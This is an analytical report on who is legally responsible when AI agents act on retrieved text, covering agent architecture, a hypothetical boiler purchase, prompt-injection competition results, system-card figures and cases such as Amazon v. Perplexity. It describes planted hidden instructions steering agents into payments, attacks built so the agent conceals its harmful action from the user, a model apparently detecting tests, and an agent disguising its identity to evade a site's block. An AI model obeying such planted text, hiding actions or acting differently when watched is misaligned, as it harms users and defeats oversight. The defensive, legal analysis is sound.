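# Who answers for what an AI agent does with information it retrieved at runtime

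## What it means for an agent to act on information it has just read

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to pursue a task, reading information and taking actions with little human supervision of each step. Agents book flights, order groceries, edit files, send emails and make payments. They also read text that neither their maker nor their user has seen, such as web pages, documents, search results and messages from other agents. If a text is false or malicious, or if the agent misreads it, the agent may do harm. Responsibility might then fall on the person who set the task, the company that runs the agent, the company that trained the model, or whoever wrote, hosted or sent the text.

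### How text reaches the agent

When a language model only produces text, only a person can act on it. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), calls such a model a "copilot" and an agent an "autopilot". *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on agents and tort (the law of civil wrongs), compares two requests. A user who asks a model to draft an email reads the draft and decides whether to send it. A user who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference may see nothing until the booking is complete. To make the booking, the agent searches several airlines, compares prices and enters the payment details, and each step depends on what it found earlier.

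Engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, define agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a program or service the agent can call, such as a search engine or a payment service.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a replacement boiler part for at most €200. The company that runs the agent, its operator, has already written standing instructions about what the agent is for and when it must ask before paying. Software combines those instructions with the user's request in the model's input, called the context. The model then generates text that includes a tool call, perhaps a search for the boiler's model number. The software runs the search, adds the results to the context and invokes the model again. The model picks a page to open, and the software fetches it and adds its text to the context.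 The cycle repeats until the model produces a final reply. By then the context may contain many pages written by strangers and only a few paragraphs from the operator and the user.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word "harness" for all the code that runs between calls to the model. Coding harnesses using the same model differed by up to 40 times in how much text they processed per solved task, and models' performance rankings changed when researchers switched harnesses. The harness also controls what stays in the context. Anthropic's engineers describe agents that keep only web links or file paths and load the content when they need it, so nobody reviews it beforehand. When the context fills up, the harness can have the model summarise the history and drop older tool results. An agent might therefore buy a boiler part after the page that recommended it has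 been reduced to a line in a summary.

Developers try to teach their models which parts of the context to obey. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, every message is labeled by source. OpenAI's own rules rank highest, then the instructions of the business that built the application, then the user's. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar rule that Claude should treat instructions inside search results, documents and tool results as information. These rules are targets, and models still sometimes obey text planted in a page because instructions and data reach them as a single stream of text.

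Even a model that followed the ranking perfectly would have to rely on retrieved content. OpenAI gives the example of a programmer who asks an agent to add a feature to some software and expects it to follow the notes in the project's files. The user with the broken boiler likewise wants the agent to find a part number on a web page and act on it. A rule against following instructions on web pages does not stop an agent from acting on false information it finds there.

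### Training and runtime

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numerical values until the model responds to a wide range of examples roughly as intended. Those values normally stay fixed while an agent works, but the context changes with each task and step. The same model may therefore buy a different part depending on which page is in its context.

Training cannot determine in advance what an agent should do with every page it reads. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that no training process can cover everything a model will encounter in real use. It adds that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the model.

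Whether a harm comes from a model's training or from a page it has just read affects who could have foreseen it. If training has left a model prone to an error, such as confusing similar part numbers, the error will probably show up for many users, and the developer has a fair chance of finding it by testing before release. A harm that starts with one page may happen once, to one user, because of what the page contained at the time. OpenAI's specification allows for a case in which a user tells the agent to follow the instructions on a web page that an attacker has altered since the user last checked it. No developer could have tested the model on that exact text, and the user had found nothing wrong when they checked the page.

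Whether a command planted in a web page succeeds depends partly on how the developer trained the model to treat such commands, and partly on what the operator allows the agent to do afterwards. It would therefore be hasty to hold the developer responsible for the model's habits and the page's author for everything else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that starts in one part of such a system and spreads through the others, as when a poisoned document leads to an action. Most of the harms at issue here follow this pattern, with at least one cause that predates the task and another that arises during it.

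### The parties

Three parties have chosen to deal with the agent. The developer trained the underlying model. The operator put the agent into service and set its tools and permissions. Many laws call the operator the deployer, while OpenAI's specification calls it the developer. The user gave the agent its task. The same person or company can fill more than one role. OpenAI is both developer and operator of ChatGPT, and a programmer who builds an agent for private use is both operator and user. Anthropic describes itself as "ultimately responsible for Claude", and also writes that operators who accept its usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. This is Anthropic's own account of the division, and it does not bind a court.

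Retrieval involves people who may never have heard of the agent. The page author writes the text, and a web host, often someone else, stores and publishes it. Lawrence, who works on browser security at Microsoft, notes in *AI Injection Attacks* (2025) that many reputable sites carry comments, advertisements and snippets from elsewhere, so a list of trustworthy sites would not guarantee that the text on them is trustworthy. The tool maker supplies the search engine that found the page or the payment service that moved the money. If the agent exchanges messages with another company's agent, that agent has its own operator.

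An agent can harm someone other than its user. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that a user in Australia asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. That person had no dealings with the agent and no contract with anyone who made or used it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues against putting the whole burden on any one of these parties. Deployers adapt the model to the setting in which the harm occurs, but they are often smaller than developers and have less technical skill. Developers understand the model better but do not control that setting. Either one, if solely liable, would answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. Dividing the burden, however, leaves the victim to work out who did what. The *International AI Safety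 Report 2026* gives this as one reason to doubt that existing liability law suits such systems, since responsibility is spread over many actors and harms are hard to trace to particular design choices. Anat Lior, a law professor interviewed by Axios, thinks the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy the models if their choices contributed to the harm.

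### Liability, accountability and auditability

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least two things. Liability is legal responsibility for a harm, and in practice it mostly decides who pays. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to ask, and to put right what went wrong. Definitions of accountability usually start from one that the political scientist Mark Bovens gave in 2007, which *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) quotes. In it, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or an auditor, which can question and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds standards for judging the conduct and a process for calling the actor to explain, and treats every element as necessary for accountability.

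Writers disagree on how accountability and liability relate. The OECD's commentary on its accountability principle treats accountability, responsibility and liability as related but different, and notes that their meanings vary between languages and cultures. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) counts liability as part of accountability and uses a single word for both. For agents, it helps to separate the two because they can fall on different parties. For example, an insurer may pay for a flooded kitchen without being able to explain why the agent ordered the part that caused it. An operator may also owe a regulator an explanation for a dangerous error even if, by luck, it caused no loss.

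In *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), Kun applies a similar definition to AI itself and finds that in too many cases people cannot question today's systems or discuss their conduct with them, let alone sanction them. In this report, liability and accountability always concern people and companies. An agent's explanation of a purchase may be useful evidence, but it does not reimburse anyone.

Neither duty is worth much if nobody can find out what happened. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to do so. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. They imagine a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Someone now has to establish what happened, whether the agent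 followed company policy, and who or what was responsible. They write that in most agent systems now in use, nobody can answer those questions with confidence.

### One purchase, four ways to go wrong

The boiler purchase can fail in four ways that differ in who made the mistake, who could have stopped it and what the user lost. In each case, the user asks the agent to buy the part for at most €200.

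In the first case, the wrong source, the agent finds a repair guide whose author printed the wrong part number by mistake. The agent copies the number correctly and buys the part for less than €200. The part does not fit properly and floods the kitchen.

In the second case, the misread source, the guide is correct. The agent takes the part number from the wrong row of the guide's boiler table, and the kitchen still floods.

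The third case is the planted instruction. Someone has added text to a page, invisible to human readers, that tells visiting agents to send €1,400 to a certain account. The agent follows the instruction and sends the money to a stranger.

In the fourth case, the false message, a seller's agent tells the buyer's agent that the user has approved a part costing €1,400. The user has not approved it, but the buyer's agent accepts the message and pays.

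| Case | Who erred | Who could have prevented it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | The page author, honestly | The author; the operator, by requiring a second source; whoever fitted the part | Physical damage |
| Misread source | The agent | The developer, with a more accurate model; the operator, with a check against the manufacturer's list; whoever fitted the part | Physical damage |
| Planted instruction | The person who hid the text, on purpose; the agent, by obeying | That person; the web host; the developer; the operator, with a payment limit | Money alone |
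| False message | The seller's agent; the buyer's agent, by believing it | The seller's operator; the buyer's operator, with a payment limit or a question to the user | Money alone |

A spending limit can stop the two €1,400 payments but not the two floods. OpenAI recommends putting an agent's agreed limits, including a maximum cost, into a structured record that the platform can enforce. If the payment service rejects anything above €200, both payments fail, whatever the agent has read. In both floods, the agent stayed within its budget and bought what it took to be the right part, so preventing them requires somebody to check that the part is right.

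OpenAI's specification also distinguishes a model that a third party has misled into pursuing the wrong goal from one that understands its task but makes a mistake in carrying it out. The planted instruction is an example of the first, and the misread table is an example of the second. The honest repair guide doesn't fit either description very well. The agent had the right goal and made no mistake of its own, unless relying on a single page was a mistake, and people will reasonably disagree about that.

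The false message poses a different problem because it reports an instruction from the user instead of giving one itself. The buyer's agent need not follow instructions from the seller's agent, which is an outsider, but the user does have authority. An agent that refuses every command from outsiders could therefore still accept the report, and the dependable way to test it is to ask the user.

The kind of loss matters because the law often treats damage to property differently from lost money. It also affects how many chances there were to avoid the harm. Before either flood, a person fitted the part by hand and might have noticed that it was wrong. No one handled the €1,400 payments before the money left. After the planted instruction, the user gets nothing for the money, whereas after the false message a part may well arrive, at seven times the limit.

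The flood looks the same to the user whether the web page's author or the agent made the mistake. In both cases, the agent ordered the wrong boiler part after reading the page. Telling the two cases apart requires the text of the page as the agent received it, and the author may have corrected the page since.

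## How retrieved text steers an agent, and how often

When an agent follows an instruction planted in text it retrieved and sends €1,400 to a stranger, it uses permissions that the user and the operator gave it. The person who wrote the instruction never touches the payment service. What the developer and the operator should have done to prevent the payment depends partly on how easily planted text can steer the agent.

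### One stream of text

A language model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats. Any token in the sequence can affect the result, wherever it came from. A part number on a web page can influence an agent's purchase, and so can a command on the same page.

The labels that developers attach to each message, such as those in OpenAI's ranking of sources, are part of the same sequence as the text they label. Training makes a model likely to follow these labels, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will ignore instructions in text labeled as data.

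Older software had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. Many websites send commands to a database in SQL, and if a site pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type something that the database then runs. Programmers can prevent this by fixing the command in advance and sending the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets it as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, explains that this fix does not work for language models because they have no separate channel for data. Developers can train a model to favour genuine instructions, or mark which text is data, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two.

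David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into acting for them. The boiler agent is allowed to spend the user's money. Someone who writes a web page is not, but can try to get the agent to spend it. David C argues that a language model, unlike an ordinary confused deputy, cannot be fully repaired. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may gain use of any tool the agent can call, and should constrain those tools with conventional software, such as a payment service that rejects anything above €200. If a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology.

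### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran to find out how often such attacks work. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against agents built on 13 models.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools for work such as shopping, finance or health care, in 15 it wrote software, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. Each scenario began with an ordinary request from a user. A participant controlled one piece of what the agent would read, such as an email or part of a web page, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In one scenario, that action was to mark an email about an important contract deadline as read, so that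 the user would miss it.

In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Software checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored the reply.

Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or about 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios in the final results, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Anthropic had proposed the competition, which might cast some doubt on its model's first place, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

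More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack. Resistance depended more on the model's family and how its developer had trained it. This matters for responsibility because it suggests that developers can do more about the problem than wait for better models.

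The headline rates also leave out many harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply hid what had happened well enough to count in only about half of those. A user who reads only such a reply has no reason to object. The agent's list of actions may still show what happened, but such lists are often too long and complicated for a person to check.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

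An attack with a 0.5% success rate can become likely to succeed at least once if the attacker repeats it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−p)^n. For p = 0.5% and n = 200, that is 1−0.995^200, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
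|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 7.2% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 8.5% | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the danger. In February 2026 Anthropic published attack results in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. VentureBeat reported that without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, whereas the formula would have given almost 100%. With safeguards, that chance was 57.1%.

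One likely reason for the gap is that an average rate mixes easy targets with hard ones. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 0.5%, but 200 attempts succeed in only about 43% of scenarios, because more attempts don't help where the attack never works. The formula is useful as a warning about repeated attempts, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

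However, the competition gives little reason to think that attackers run out of ideas. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no general slowdown over the weeks.

### Newer models

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows that the model resists attacks better than the earlier Opus 4.8. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards in place.

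Opus 5's 2.0% rate is for up to 15 attempts and comes from a different test than Opus 4.5's 0.5% rate in the competition, so the higher figure does not mean that Opus 5 is weaker. If the attempts were independent, 2.0% within 15 would correspond to about 0.13% per attempt.

Finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that browser agents face, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level.

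OpenAI's figures show that an agent is much harder to protect from what it reads than from what its user types. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers the results OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 in August 2026. The Sol version failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. Attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files or tool outputs succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, depending on the version. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for the next generation. Against GPT-6 Sol, 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones succeeded.

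The very low figure for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 warrants some caution because the attacks were generated by GPT-Red, an OpenAI model built to find weaknesses in other models. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train the models it releases, so GPT-5.6 Sol may be better prepared for GPT-Red's attacks than for those of an inventive person with a different approach.

Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared in November. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested. If a model acts more carefully when it detects a test, its test scores will overstate its safety in actual use.

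### Why a contest rate is not an everyday rate

Every attempt in the competition put a hostile text in front of the agent, so the competition measured only how often planted instructions work once the agent encounters them. Most pages that an agent reads in ordinary use contain no planted instruction. The chance of harm from opening a page is the chance that it contains such an instruction multiplied by the chance that the instruction works.

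It also made the attacker's job easier. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attacks and knew which action the agent had to take. A stranger who plants text on a web page usually knows neither. The organisers asked for the models to run without the filters that some companies add, and most models worked without the step-by-step reasoning that may help them resist. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, and warn against reading them as rates of real attacks.

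That is fair for the average attempt, but the average includes many failed ones, and a real attacker can test texts in private and publish only one that works. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same model, those against the Claude and GPT families worked again at least half the time. If an agent opens a page prepared this way, the attack's chance of success may be closer to one in two than one in 200.

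Attacks that succeed against one model can also work on others. When the researchers took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and tried them on the other models, they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. A group of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Because one well-made text can work on agents from several companies, choosing a less popular model gives an operator limited protection.

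Planted instructions have also threatened products in everyday use. Cross cites a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that could let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

### Errors without an attacker

None of these rates applies to the two floods, because nobody tried to deceive the agent in either case. How often agents misread a source and how often they rely on a wrong one also have to be measured differently. To measure misreading, a tester compares each statement in an answer with the page cited for it and counts the statements that the page does not support. This check would not catch a wrong source. The agent's part number matches the guide, so the citation would pass even though the part leaks. Catching that error requires an independent source, such as the manufacturer's list.

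Developers do test for false statements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats hallucinations (things a model makes up) separately from prompt injection, and examines performance in cases that users had flagged. Flagged cases are useful for finding faults, but they are not a random sample of answers, so a court could not use a rate measured on them to determine how often an ordinary user gets a wrong part number. The rate also might not distinguish an invented number from one that the agent copied from a bad page.

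Small error rates also add up without an attacker repeating the attempt. If an agent reads each fact correctly 99% of the time and a task depends on 20 facts, at least one fact will be wrong in about 18% of tasks, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, errors may well cluster. A confusing table can mislead the same model every time, so rereading it may only produce the same wrong number.

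### Is the problem nearly solved?

The case for optimism is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. Opus 5's rate is less than half its predecessor's. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Even without a built-in boundary, training can make a model very reliable at ignoring instructions in retrieved text, and one failure in a million pages would be good enough for many purchases.

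Other evidence favours David C's view that some risk will remain. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published when Opus 4.5 was new, called it "far from a solved problem", despite that model's strong results. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers who adapted to a particular defence got past systems with a reported attack success rate of zero.

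The sceptics have the stronger argument for now, at least where an agent can spend money or disclose private data. Developers have made attacks much harder, and will probably make them harder still, but good test scores do not provide the guarantee that a database gets from receiving data separately from commands. The companies that sell these models publish the remaining failure rates, so an operator can hardly call a planted instruction unforeseeable, and that will matter when a court decides what reasonable care required.

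## Whether the act belongs to the user, the operator or the developer

Before a court asks whether anyone was careless, it has to decide whose conduct it is judging, a step lawyers call attribution. When a shop's cashier overcharges a customer, the law can treat the overcharge as the shop's act. An AI agent is not a legal person and has no money, so a court must attribute what the agent did to a person or a company before it can hold anyone liable.

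Whether an agent's act belongs to the user, the operator or the developer may depend on the legal question. The same agent could count as acting for its user when a seller seeks payment for an order, and for its operator when someone seeks compensation for data the agent leaked.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first US federal appeals court to apply a computer-access law to an AI agent did so in a dispute over shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can find and buy products on request.

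Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, describes how the parts work together. The browser fetches a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction for the next step. The Assistant carries out that step in the browser, and the browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon.

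Such an agent has to work inside the user's logged-in session to buy anything. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that the browser can use the user's passwords and login cookies without sending them to the company that runs the model. To the shop, the agent is then more or less indistinguishable from the user.

Amazon requires AI agents to identify themselves, but Perplexity's Comet identified itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon sued in November 2025. Its complaint, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to evade it. Perplexity replied publicly that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", according to Payments Dive, and compared the agent to the user's own assistant or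 employee.

Amazon's main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the principal federal law against hacking, which forbids, among other things, intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Amazon also sued under a similar California statute. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a lawsuit continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and that users' permission to enter their own accounts could not replace Amazon's authorisation. The order never took effect because courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

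The reasoning assumed that Perplexity was the one entering Amazon's computers. Stockopedia reports that at the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested it could be seen that way because the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity uses it to go in.

On August 4, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, rejected that view and cancelled the injunction. The three judges found that Perplexity's servers had not communicated directly with Amazon's. They also concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, rather than Perplexity using the Assistant as its own means of getting in. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent back instructions, but that alone did not count as entering Amazon's computers.

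The Assistant could not be the one who entered either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read that word as covering people and companies but not tools, however advanced. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in.

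Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains how the court dealt with two earlier cases that had reached different results. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, but it assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers and focused on whether it had permission. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a browser extension passively collected data that had already reached the user's computer, and the court in that case found no access. The Assistant did more than the extension, but Perplexity's servers likewise had no direct contact with the website.

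The step from "the user's browser made the request" to "the user accessed Amazon" is the most debatable part of the ruling. A Comet user may type one sentence, after which Perplexity's servers determine every click. The court's view is still convincing as a reading of a law against breaking into computers, because the login and the computer that connected to Amazon both belonged to the user. Perplexity's control over the clicks would matter far more if the question were who had bought the wrong thing.

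On August 18, Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing, according to MLex (2026), that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents. The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how its own servers behaved. The ruling rests on a description of how those servers work, so an error in that description could matter a good deal.

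### What a different design might change

If the browser ran in Perplexity's data centre instead of on the user's computer, as in some agent products, the user could type the same request and receive the same item, but Perplexity's machines would contact Amazon directly. Ropes & Gray think this design might lead to a different result, and Wilson Sonsini advise companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use.

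Keeping the browser on the user's machine may not always be enough to make the user the legally relevant actor. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman predicts that courts will look closely at how a provider helps its users, and that a provider which crosses a still undefined line will become that actor. Goldman compares two older disputes. In the *Cablevision* case, customers of a remote video-recording service pressed the record button, and the court held that they, not the service, made the copies. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and, on Goldman's reading of unclear facts, also relayed their requests through its own internet addresses.

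Where the browser runs is a reasonable test for who entered a computer, but a poor one for who should answer for harm. Moving the browser from a laptop to a data centre doesn't change what the user knows about the pages the agent reads, and the operator's model chooses the same clicks in both designs.

The judges wrote that they were not establishing a new legal regime for agents, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other contexts, including tort claims. They also ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win, not on the final outcome. Amazon warned in its complaint that criminals could hijack Comet's agent and steal customers' data, but the appeal concerned the agent's ordinary shopping, so the judges did not have to decide who would be responsible for a purchase made by a hijacked agent.

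A footnote preserved Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service with its users, which can matter as much as the CFAA. Ropes & Gray recall that hiQ, which collected public LinkedIn profiles, won an important CFAA ruling from the Ninth Circuit in 2022. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. If it is the user who accesses Amazon, the user may also be in breach of Amazon's terms.

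### Companies that speak or decide through software

When a company uses software to deal with the public, attribution is usually easier. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian small-claims case, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that customers could apply for the reduction after travelling, but the airline's policy, on a page the answer linked to, did not allow this. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

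The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part against another. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot describing its own company's policy. An agent that repeats a third party's mistake is a harder case, although the error would look the same to the customer.

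*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the liability of a software supplier. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and alleges that the software rejected applicants because of race, age and disability. US discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the district court that also heard Amazon's case, let the claims go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to the complaint, employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting candidates, a traditional part of hiring, and its software did more than apply their criteria mechanically.

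The ruling treated Workday, a company that can own property and pay damages, as the agent, rather than its software. It did not find that Workday had discriminated. By the same reasoning, a user who hands a purchase such as the boiler over to an operator's service might be hiring the operator, which would then owe the user the duties of someone trusted to act on another's behalf. Operators usually write their terms to avoid such duties. In a 2025 cease-and-desist letter, for example, Amazon claimed that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure.

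California now bars the argument that Air Canada tried. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. The law does not determine whether the developer, the operator or the user is liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and show that someone else was partly at fault. If an agent follows an instruction hidden in text it retrieved, a California operator can therefore still argue that the person who hid it shares the blame.

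### Does an agent that obeys a stranger act within its authority?

The law of agency determines when one person's act counts as another's. The person who acts is the agent, and the person they act for is the principal. US courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the rules by the judges, professors and practising lawyers of the American Law Institute. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if the program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. The rules for human agents therefore apply to AI agents only by analogy.

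Whether courts treat an AI agent as a tool or an employee affects who pays for the harm it causes. Someone who uses a tool is generally liable for harm to others only if they were careless, while an employer is liable for an employee's wrongful acts at work even if the employer took every care. Perplexity compared agents to hired labour to argue that users may send one into a shop. If courts took that comparison literally, those users could owe damages for mistakes they had no chance to prevent.

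Human agents have actual authority to do what they reasonably believe their principal wants, based only on the principal's own words and conduct. The planted instruction creates no such authority because it came from a stranger, and nothing in the user's request for a boiler part suggests a €1,400 payment to an unknown account. A program may have no beliefs, but a court could ask what a reasonable person in its position would have understood from the user's request and the operator's settings.

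The result is less obvious in OpenAI's example of the altered web page, because the user told the agent to follow that page and so accepted in advance instructions that someone else wrote. Even so, a person sent to follow a repair guide would not normally think the guide could authorise them to empty their employer's account. But an altered instruction to buy a slightly more expensive part might well fall within the authority the user gave.

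Under the rule of apparent authority, a principal is bound if something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. The person who planted the instruction cannot rely on this rule, because they know that the user never agreed, but an honest seller might be able to. If the hidden text makes the agent order €1,400 of tools from an ordinary shop, the shop sees the user's account, address and saved card. It has no way of knowing that the user and the agent had agreed on a €200 limit, and it could plausibly hold the user to the order.

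Disclosure could change that, because a shop that knows it is dealing with an AI agent has more reason to question an unusual order than one that sees only a Chrome browser. If agents identified themselves, as Amazon demands, Amazon would have more control over its customers' shopping, but sellers could also find it harder to argue that they reasonably relied on a strange purchase.

Neither form of authority decides who compensates an injured outsider. Under US law, an employer's liability for an employee's act generally depends on whether the act was within the scope of employment. That scope covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not independent conduct that the employee does not intend to serve the employer at all. A clerk who falls for a forged email and sends a customer's address to a thief has no authority to do so but is still trying to do the job,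 so the employer may have to compensate the customer. By analogy, an agent that obeys planted text while answering its operator's mail would still be acting within the scope of its work, even though it had no authority to do what the text said.

A competing analogy is that a stranger who hides an instruction in text the agent retrieves has taken over the operator's tool. *Amazon v. Perplexity* treats a tool's acts as those of the person who uses it, and the stranger is using the agent too. That makes a good case for treating the stranger as an actor in their own right. The operator may still be responsible, because two people can be responsible for the same harm and the stranger is often impossible to find.

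In payment law, liability for a loss can depend on this choice. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer, which it defines as one started by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer. If the agent is the user's tool, the bank can argue that the user started the payment. The user can answer that the stranger started it by steering the user's tool. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, the test is whether the payer consented to the payment, which leads to much the same argument. Consent to let an agent pay for a boiler part is hard to interpret as consent to pay a thief, unless the payment service's terms define consent very broadly.

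### Supervision and the case for the operator

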